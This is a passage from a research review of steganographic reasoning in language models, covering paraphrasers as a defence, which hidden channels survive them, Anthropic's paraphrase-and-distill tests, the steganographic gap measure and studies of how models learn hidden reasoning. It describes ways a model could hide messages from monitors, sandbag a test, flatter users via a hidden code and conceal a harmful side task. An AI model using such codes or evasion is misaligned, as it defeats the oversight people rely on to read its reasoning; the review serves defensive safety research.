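Roger and Greenblatt let the paraphraser adapt last, which Mutant-X's success against fixed attributors showed to be an advantage. They do this because developers could train a model, freeze its weights, and then train a paraphraser to remove any hidden code the model had learned. They therefore exclude schemes that exploit a weakness in one paraphraser, such as a sentence structure it doesn't change, because further training could correct the weakness.

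They did not do that training themselves. Their paraphraser was GPT-3.5 with a short prompt, so the 3-bit figure depends on a developer fixing any weakness a model finds in the paraphraser. It would not apply to a model trained against the paraphraser.

### What paraphrasing did to the answers

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5's context-aware paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. The paraphrases also scored higher than explanations GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing only GPT-4's final answer, so the paraphraser was using GPT-4's reasoning and not just solving the problem again. On the general requests, paraphrasing lowered the scores of both models' answers by 8%.

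These scores measure how good an answer looks, and for the maths problems they ignore whether the final answer is correct. A paraphrase can score well and still change what the text says. One published example asks about drawing a king and then a heart from a pack of cards. The original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20, while the paraphrase gives the correct product, 1/208. The correction improves the answer, but it hides the mistake from anyone using the paraphrase to check the original model's reasoning.

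### What 60 bits could do

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 20-kilobyte reasoning trace (around 3,300 words) could still hold 60 hidden bits. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers by Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which reflects how much freedom the model has in choosing its words. Their figures work out to a little over 600 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a 20-kilobyte trace would have more than 12,000 bits of entropy, and 60 bits is about half a percent of that.

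Sixty bits can encode the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions or a twelve-letter word. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the model would use them for. A long hidden calculation would have to pass on a series of intermediate results, and Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing at several points in the reasoning trace to interrupt it. If a developer paraphrased every two kilobytes, each stretch could pass at most 6 hidden bits to the next on average, enough to pick out one of 64 values.

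A few hidden bits can be enough for a simpler task. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to tell users what they wanted to hear on political questions, which required it to first work out each user's politics from indirect clues. The model matched the user's views 54% of the time when it answered directly, and 80% of the time when it could first encode an intermediate result in its text. That result was one of 18 possible values, or at most 4.2 bits, which would fit into about 1.4 kilobytes of text at the rate that survives paraphrasing. A control model that wrote the same kind of text but encoded a random value did no better than the model that answered directly, so the gain came from the hidden information. However, in two of six training runs, the model never learned to use the code accurately.

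The timing of the paraphrase also matters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that if a developer paraphrases only occasionally, a model could finish a long stretch of hidden reasoning and then state the outcome as part of the text's ordinary meaning. The paraphraser would remove the hidden steps only after the model had used them, and it would preserve the outcome.

### Six channels for one bit

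Anwar and colleagues tested whether a paraphraser can block a single bit of hidden information. A model summarises a loan application, and a reader decides from the summary alone whether to accept or reject the application. They made the correct decision depend entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and excluded summaries that mentioned nationality openly. A reader who judged only by the applicant's finances would be right about 70% of the time, and could do better only by detecting a hidden sign of nationality.

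They tested six channels, two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. For each channel, they trained an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on a mixture of writing such summaries and reading them, then used it as both writer and reader. On the original summaries, the reader was right every time for all six channels.

An untrained copy of the same model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per channel under two sets of instructions. The mild instructions are adapted from the prompt in the paraphrase-and-distill test, which Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning. Under these, the paraphraser was told to use standard phrasing but keep the structure and every detail. Under the aggressive instructions, it was told that the text may contain hidden signals and that it should replace the formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure while preserving the meaning.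 Between 27% and 54% of the word pairs in the mild paraphrases were new, compared with 68% to 84% in the aggressive ones.

The table gives the reader's accuracy, averaged over three training runs, with the surviving share in brackets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Location of the signal | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, channel 1 | 100% (100%) | 61% (22%) |
| Formatting, channel 2 | 96% (92%) | 74% (48%) |
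| Wording, channel 1 | 84% (68%) | 38% (−24%) |
| Wording, channel 2 | 50% (0%) | 52% (4%) |
| Meaning, channel 1 | 100% (100%) | 95% (90%) |
| Meaning, channel 2 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The meaning channels survived almost untouched, as expected, since a paraphraser is meant to preserve meaning. The mild paraphraser also left the formatting channels nearly intact, probably because it was instructed to keep the structure, as in Modarres and colleagues' study of fingerprints. The formatting results are the easiest to improve on. In some of the published examples, even the aggressive paraphraser kept formatting it was instructed to standardise, which a simple clean-up program could have standardised reliably.

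The mild paraphraser completely removed one of the two wording channels and left about two thirds of the other. Both were simple codes that relied on a single feature of the text. Their survival depended on whether the paraphraser happened to change that feature, so knowing the type of channel would not have been enough to predict the result.

### A reader trained only on the originals

The reader in this experiment was trained on original summaries and never retrained on paraphrases. Its low scores may therefore understate how much of the signal survived, as those of Armstrong's fingerprint classifier did before retraining. The high scores are more reliable, because a reader that is right every time has clearly detected the signal. Nobody has published results for the six channels with a retrained reader.

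The reader's score of 38% shows that some information about nationality survived paraphrasing. If none had, and the reader had nothing else to go on, it would have been right about half the time. Anyone who noticed that it was usually wrong could reverse its verdicts and be right 62% of the time. By the Fano bound, a score of either 38% or 62% implies at least 0.04 bits per summary when the two options are equally likely. That is very little compared with the full bit in the original, but a retrained reader might find more.

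The paraphraser may have tended to put something in one group's summaries that the reader mistook for the other group's sign, which would be a partial version of the swap between Ann's and Ben's words. Scores for this channel varied by only about two points across the three training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A test with a retrained reader would need a different baseline. The original reader could fall to 50% on summaries that still described the applicant's finances because it had learned to depend on the code and largely ignore the finances. A retrained reader could learn to use the finances, and would score about 70% even if the paraphraser had removed the code completely. Only accuracy above that level would be evidence that the code had survived.

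### Damage from aggressive paraphrasing

Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 100 original summaries per channel with their paraphrases. It rated the content as preserved in 97% of cases for the mild paraphraser and 84% for the aggressive one, whose rate ranged from 76% to 88% depending on the channel.

Many of the errors involve numbers. One paraphrase replaces an applicant's spending of $71,190 a year and earnings of $50,671 with a statement that their costs are higher than their earnings. Another turns annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, which would put the applicant's spending at almost eight times their income, yet it also says that the applicant earns more than they spend. Lengths of time also change, with twelve years in a job becoming "a decade and a half".

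The aggressive paraphraser also changed "full-time" to "permanent", although a full-time job can be temporary. In one summary, it omitted most of a section about an applicant's 16 years of steady work. It sometimes added claims that were not in the original.

To see whether such errors affect decisions, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 ordinary summaries that contained no code and gave them to a reader trained on ordinary summaries. The reader's accuracy was 69% on the originals, 67% after mild paraphrasing and 66% after aggressive paraphrasing. After aggressive paraphrasing, it accepted 74% of the applicants it should have accepted, up from 71%, but rejected only 59% of those it should have rejected, down from 67%. The vaguer paraphrases had lost some figures that counted against an applicant, such as high expenses.

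The 84% figure is uncertain. The judge was the same Qwen model that wrote the paraphrases, so it could have missed its own mistakes. It could also have been too strict, since in one example it marked as degraded, the main change was that the paraphraser wrote the amounts out in words. The shift in loan decisions is better evidence of real damage because it doesn't depend on the judge.

Anwar and colleagues found that none of their paraphrasers could both preserve the content and remove the signal across all six channels. But a signal in the wording can sometimes be removed without damaging the content. The mild paraphraser reduced one wording channel to chance, and the judge found no damage in any of the 100 summaries it checked for that channel. A better paraphraser might do the same for the other wording channel, but no faithful paraphraser can do it for the channels that carry the signal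 in the meaning.

A paraphraser can also make a hidden signal readable instead of removing it. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to paraphrase traces in which a model had used a private code while tracking coin flips. They rewarded the paraphraser when its version helped a model without the code as much as it helped the model that wrote the trace, and penalised it when the writer's answers changed. The trained paraphraser put the coded steps into plain language that a monitor could read, which almost eliminated the difference in how much the traces helped the two models. Training requires a model that can already use the code, and tracking coin flips is far simpler than the reasoning in most traces.

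### Why the two results are compatible

The codes that survived paraphrasing perfectly in Anwar and colleagues' study carried only one bit per summary. The published summaries run from about 300 to 1,300 characters, so these codes carried about one to three bits per kilobyte, roughly within Roger and Greenblatt's upper limit of 3. A paraphraser that let every one of those bits through would have scored about as well on Roger and Greenblatt's measure as their own did. Their result limits the amount of hidden information but does not guarantee that a paraphraser will remove any particular bit.

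A single bit is also easier to protect than a long message, because the writer can repeat it throughout the text. Suppose a summary repeats the same bit in 25 places, and after paraphrasing the reader gets each one right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over the 25 gives the right answer about 85% of the time. If those places held 25 different bits, the reader would almost never recover the whole message. Roger and Greenblatt's longest messages had 30 bits, and under their formula a message was lost if one bit was wrong.

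The channels also differed. Some of Roger and Greenblatt's schemes added material that the question did not require, which a context-aware paraphraser could leave out. Anwar and colleagues' meaning channels were part of the assessment of the applicant. Their paraphrasers were not told what the summaries were for, and no one penalised summaries that looked abnormal. Those two safeguards might have weakened some of the six channels, though a meaning channel that looked like ordinary financial judgement would probably have passed both.

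Roger and Greenblatt foresaw this limit. They note that when a model illustrates an idea with an example, a weaker paraphraser may not be able to find another that works as well, so any information hidden in the choice survives. They propose penalising models for unusual choices when a standard one is available. Later work confirms that signals carried by content survive rewording. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues show this in *IdeaLens* (2026) through experiments on the origin of a text's ideas, and *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) shows it through formal analysis.

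It is less clear how either result applies to a current model's reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt used models that are now far out of date, and they warn that a more advanced model might find codes human programmers would not think of. Paraphrasers have also improved, but the gap in ability between the writer and a paraphraser weak enough to trust could be wider than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Anwar and colleagues planted clean, simple codes, and they expect a code that emerges in training to be noisier and easier to disrupt. They also point out that loan summaries offer many ways to hide a signal in the meaning. A mathematical argument offers fewer, though a model could still hide a signal in its choice of which approach to try first.

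## Whether current models' reasoning depends on its wording

Researchers have planted codes that survive paraphrasing, but *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that nobody has yet observed a production model hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text. Reading the traces can't rule this out, since a good code would look like ordinary prose. Anthropic has instead tested whether its models' reasoning still works after another model rewords it.

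### The paraphrase-and-distill test

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 study of how many hidden bits get past a paraphraser, described the test on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Collect traces that led to correct answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for good answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
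3. Take two copies of the base model, the version that existed before reinforcement learning, and train one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. Training a model to imitate another's output in this way is called distillation.
4. Compare the two copies' accuracy on new problems.

The test assumes that any code emerged during reinforcement learning, so both copies start without it. If the code was in the wording and helped the model reach its answers, only the copy trained on the originals could learn it, so the other copy should do worse.

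Paraphrasing each paragraph while the model is still reasoning would be simpler. Roger tried this, but it seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. A copy trained on paraphrased traces has learned to reason in that style, so the style should not distract it.

### Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

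Roger took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version saved partway through training, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. The two copies of the base model had very similar accuracy on MATH, measured on 1,500 answers. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in the checkpoint's performance on the benchmark.

A second set of paraphrases, made in chunks with a slightly different prompt, gave slightly worse results, perhaps because their style was less consistent. Roger also repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They were much less accurate, but training on paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

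Equal accuracy would be little evidence about wording if the copies could solve the problems without a reasoning trace. Roger therefore trained one model to leave the trace empty and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it time to compute without writing out any reasoning. Both did poorly, so the content of the traces mattered.

Another experiment deleted words at random, which should damage a fragile code. Deleting 5% of the words slightly lowered the accuracy of one of the weaker models, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, with no significant difference between originals and paraphrases. Roger considers this ambiguous, because it is also hard for a base model to imitate badly damaged text.

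In the published examples, the paraphraser left most equations unchanged and kept the steps in order, but it also introduced errors. In one trace, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then starts to double-check. The paraphrase has "This is wrong" before the check of the same correct answer. The copy trained on such paraphrases still did about as well as the other copy, so its accuracy did not depend on every remark being paraphrased faithfully.

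The test can also miss small effects. With 1,500 answers from each copy, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly two to four points, depending on how accurate the copies are. A code that added one point to the model's score could easily go unnoticed.

### The test in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the test for the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (February 2026), the safety report published with that model, and again for the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026).

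| Source of the traces | Number of traces | Paraphraser | Maths test | Accuracy of the two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH | Very close |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025 | Very similar |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Internal benchmark | Very similar |

The two later tests used new instructions because the 2025 paraphraser had more often repeated large chunks of the original. This makes them better tests for codes in the wording. Both used traces from before the end of training, but Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually and notes that most of the reinforcement learning was already done.

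The Opus 4.6 result is less precise than Roger's. It comes from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, and each copy answered each problem 16 times. With 480 answers per copy, chance could produce a difference of about four to six points between copies.

Both system cards conclude that humans can probably understand most of the information the models use in their maths traces. The tests don't fully support this conclusion. They suggest that the useful information survives paraphrasing, but a signal carried by the meaning would survive too, and a human reader might not notice it.

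In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also uses the result to argue more broadly that if a topic does not appear legibly in the trace, the model is probably not reasoning about it through a long series of steps. The model can still do whatever fits into a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" also helps a little by giving it more forward passes, but the extra computation has to happen almost entirely in parallel.

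Even if this argument holds, the trace may omit things that matter, and paraphrasing cannot reveal what is missing. In Anthropic tests where a model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time.

The tests also covered only maths without tools, while some of the training pressure that might produce a code arose in other tasks. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the programs that assign rewards access to Mythos Preview's traces in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If rewards depend on what a trace contains, a model may learn to make the trace look acceptable. *Anthropic repeatedly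 accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the error significantly lowers confidence that the traces reflect a model's intent to misbehave.

In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to have publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on encoded content, but it has one on how well the model can control what its trace contains. Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models Anthropic has tested, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

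### What equal accuracy can mean

Anwar and colleagues object that the two copies could be equally accurate either because the traces contained no code or because both copies learned a code that survived paraphrasing. Their mild paraphraser left the code intact in five of six planted channels. The copies could also be equally accurate if the one trained on the originals saw too few examples to learn the code.

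A difference in accuracy would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have dropped a legitimate step or written in a style harder for a base model to learn.

Roger's test is easier to defend for codes in the wording. Ordinary training puts no pressure on a code to resist paraphrasing, so one that emerged there could survive only by luck. The paraphraser also doesn't have to remove the whole code, since partial damage should lower accuracy. Suppose a code adds ten points to a model's score and the benefit shrinks in proportion to the signal. Removing the whole code would lower the score by ten points, which the test would easily detect, but removing a third would lower it by only about three, which the test might miss.

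However, the copy trained on paraphrases works like an adaptive attributor, so it could learn a code that the paraphraser had only moved to other words. Roger tried to prevent this by making the paraphraser's word choices partly random and telling it to follow standard conventions. The three results are therefore reasonable evidence that these models' maths did not depend heavily on a code in the wording, though they don't rule out a small contribution. They are much weaker evidence about codes in the meaning, which a faithful paraphraser preserves for both copies to learn.

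The test also detects only hidden content that helps solve the problem. If a trace contained a concealed note about something else, such as whether the model believed it was being tested, the paraphraser could remove the note completely without affecting the model's maths score.

### The steganographic gap

Measuring the steganographic gap does not require removing the suspected code. Anwar and colleagues call the model suspected of knowing the code the receiver and the comparable model without it the sentinel, and define the gap as

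Δ = [U_R(with trace) − U_R(without)] − [U_S(with trace) − U_S(without)]

U_R and U_S measure how well the receiver and the sentinel do on a chosen task, for example by the percentage of correct answers. Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the trace's usable information that only the receiver can use.

Suppose the trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 74%. The receiver leads by 16 points with the trace, but it already led by 10 points without it. The receiver gains 30 points and the sentinel gains 24, so the gap is 6 points and the normalised gap is 0.2.

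The gap can also help explain why accuracy falls after paraphrasing. If the receiver's accuracy drops from 90% to 84% and the sentinel's stays at 74%, both now gain 24 points and the gap is zero, as we would expect if the paraphraser had removed a code. If both drop by six points, the gap is still six points, which suggests that the paraphraser damaged content both readers were using and left the code in place.

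Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models with known codes. In the coin-flip task, they had trained a model to reason in a private code. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had never learned the code and about zero when the two readers were identical. In the loan summaries, the receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 points on all six channels. After aggressive paraphrasing, its lead on the two meaning channels was still 42 and 30 points. The measure therefore detected the type of signal that the paraphrase-and-distill test is least able to detect.

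A gap can arise partly because the sentinel is unfamiliar with the text. On one formatting channel, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the summaries were unlike those it had trained on. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. This reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35 without changing the code.

This problem would be harder to avoid with a frontier model. Its base model could serve as a sentinel but has not had the same training in reasoning, so the frontier model might get more from a trace simply because it is better at using traces. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with highly capable sentinels is stronger evidence of a code, but it still cannot show that the model hid anything on purpose.

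The result also depends on the task. In one experiment, the researchers disguised the words in maths traces but left the numbers alone. The gap was near zero when readers had to solve the problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when they had to say whether the trace mentioned being evaluated. Someone who tested only maths would have missed the disguised words, and the paraphrase-and-distill test has the same weakness. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a range of tasks chosen for the dangers that matter most.

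A model that knows about the test could also hide the gap by deliberately doing badly. It would have to match the sentinel's performance, since ignoring its own trace altogether would look suspicious. Testers could make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret. The gap also won't reflect a message that affects the model's behaviour only after the test.

### Hiding a message and reasoning in secret

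All these tests look for a code that a model already uses, whereas Schulz and colleagues studied how easily models can learn one. They distinguish hiding a message from reasoning in hidden form. A model hiding a message receives some values and conceals them in an ordinary answer to an unrelated question. A model reasoning in hidden form must work out each value from the one before, using its concealed notes as a scratchpad while it writes the answer.

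Given instructions and examples, several of eight frontier models could hide messages accurately without making a monitor suspicious. When they had to calculate the hidden values themselves, they got the first few right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first values internally and only hid the results.

Training produced a similar difference. With reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hide messages almost perfectly in about 100 steps. Its accuracy on hidden reasoning was only 69% after 760 steps, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained six models directly on correct examples, in eleven combinations of model and task. In six combinations, the models learned hidden reasoning but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they had to learn to hide messages. In the other five, they did not learn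 it before training stopped.

The models quickly learned to reason in a form that was illegible but not disguised as innocent text. Concealment and reasoning are therefore each easy to learn, but combining them is hard. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has too much to do in one forward pass, because it must read its last hidden value, calculate the next, conceal it and continue the visible answer. *NEST* (2026) also found that frontier models could do only the simplest hidden reasoning, in toy counting tasks, though they were improving.

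The number of hidden bits that can survive paraphrasing therefore determines only part of the risk. Even if 60 bits get through, the model might be unable to use them as working notes for a calculation. Capacity matters more directly when the message is short, such as a decision to accept or reject an applicant, and the model can work it out in a single forward pass.

These findings also partly support one of Anwar and colleagues' objections. If models need thousands of training steps to learn hidden reasoning from clean examples, a base model might not learn it from about 10,000 ordinary traces. That would make a code less likely to arise, but it would also make the paraphrase-and-distill test more likely to miss one that did.

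The one exception to this difficulty came when the visible task involved many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 could then reason in hidden form after seeing only instructions and examples, but the other eight models tested could not. It solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The smaller Qwen model learned to do the same within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A Qwen model about ten times larger learned it even when the reward depended only on the final answer, although the researchers had described the code in its instructions.

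Schulz and colleagues measured what models can learn when deliberately taught, not what they are likely to learn by accident. They also tested the frontier models only with prompts, the weakest of their three methods, so those models might do better with training. They warn that AI agents' transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names. In the task where hidden reasoning came easily, the encoding was in the answer's content, so a faithful paraphrase would have preserved it.
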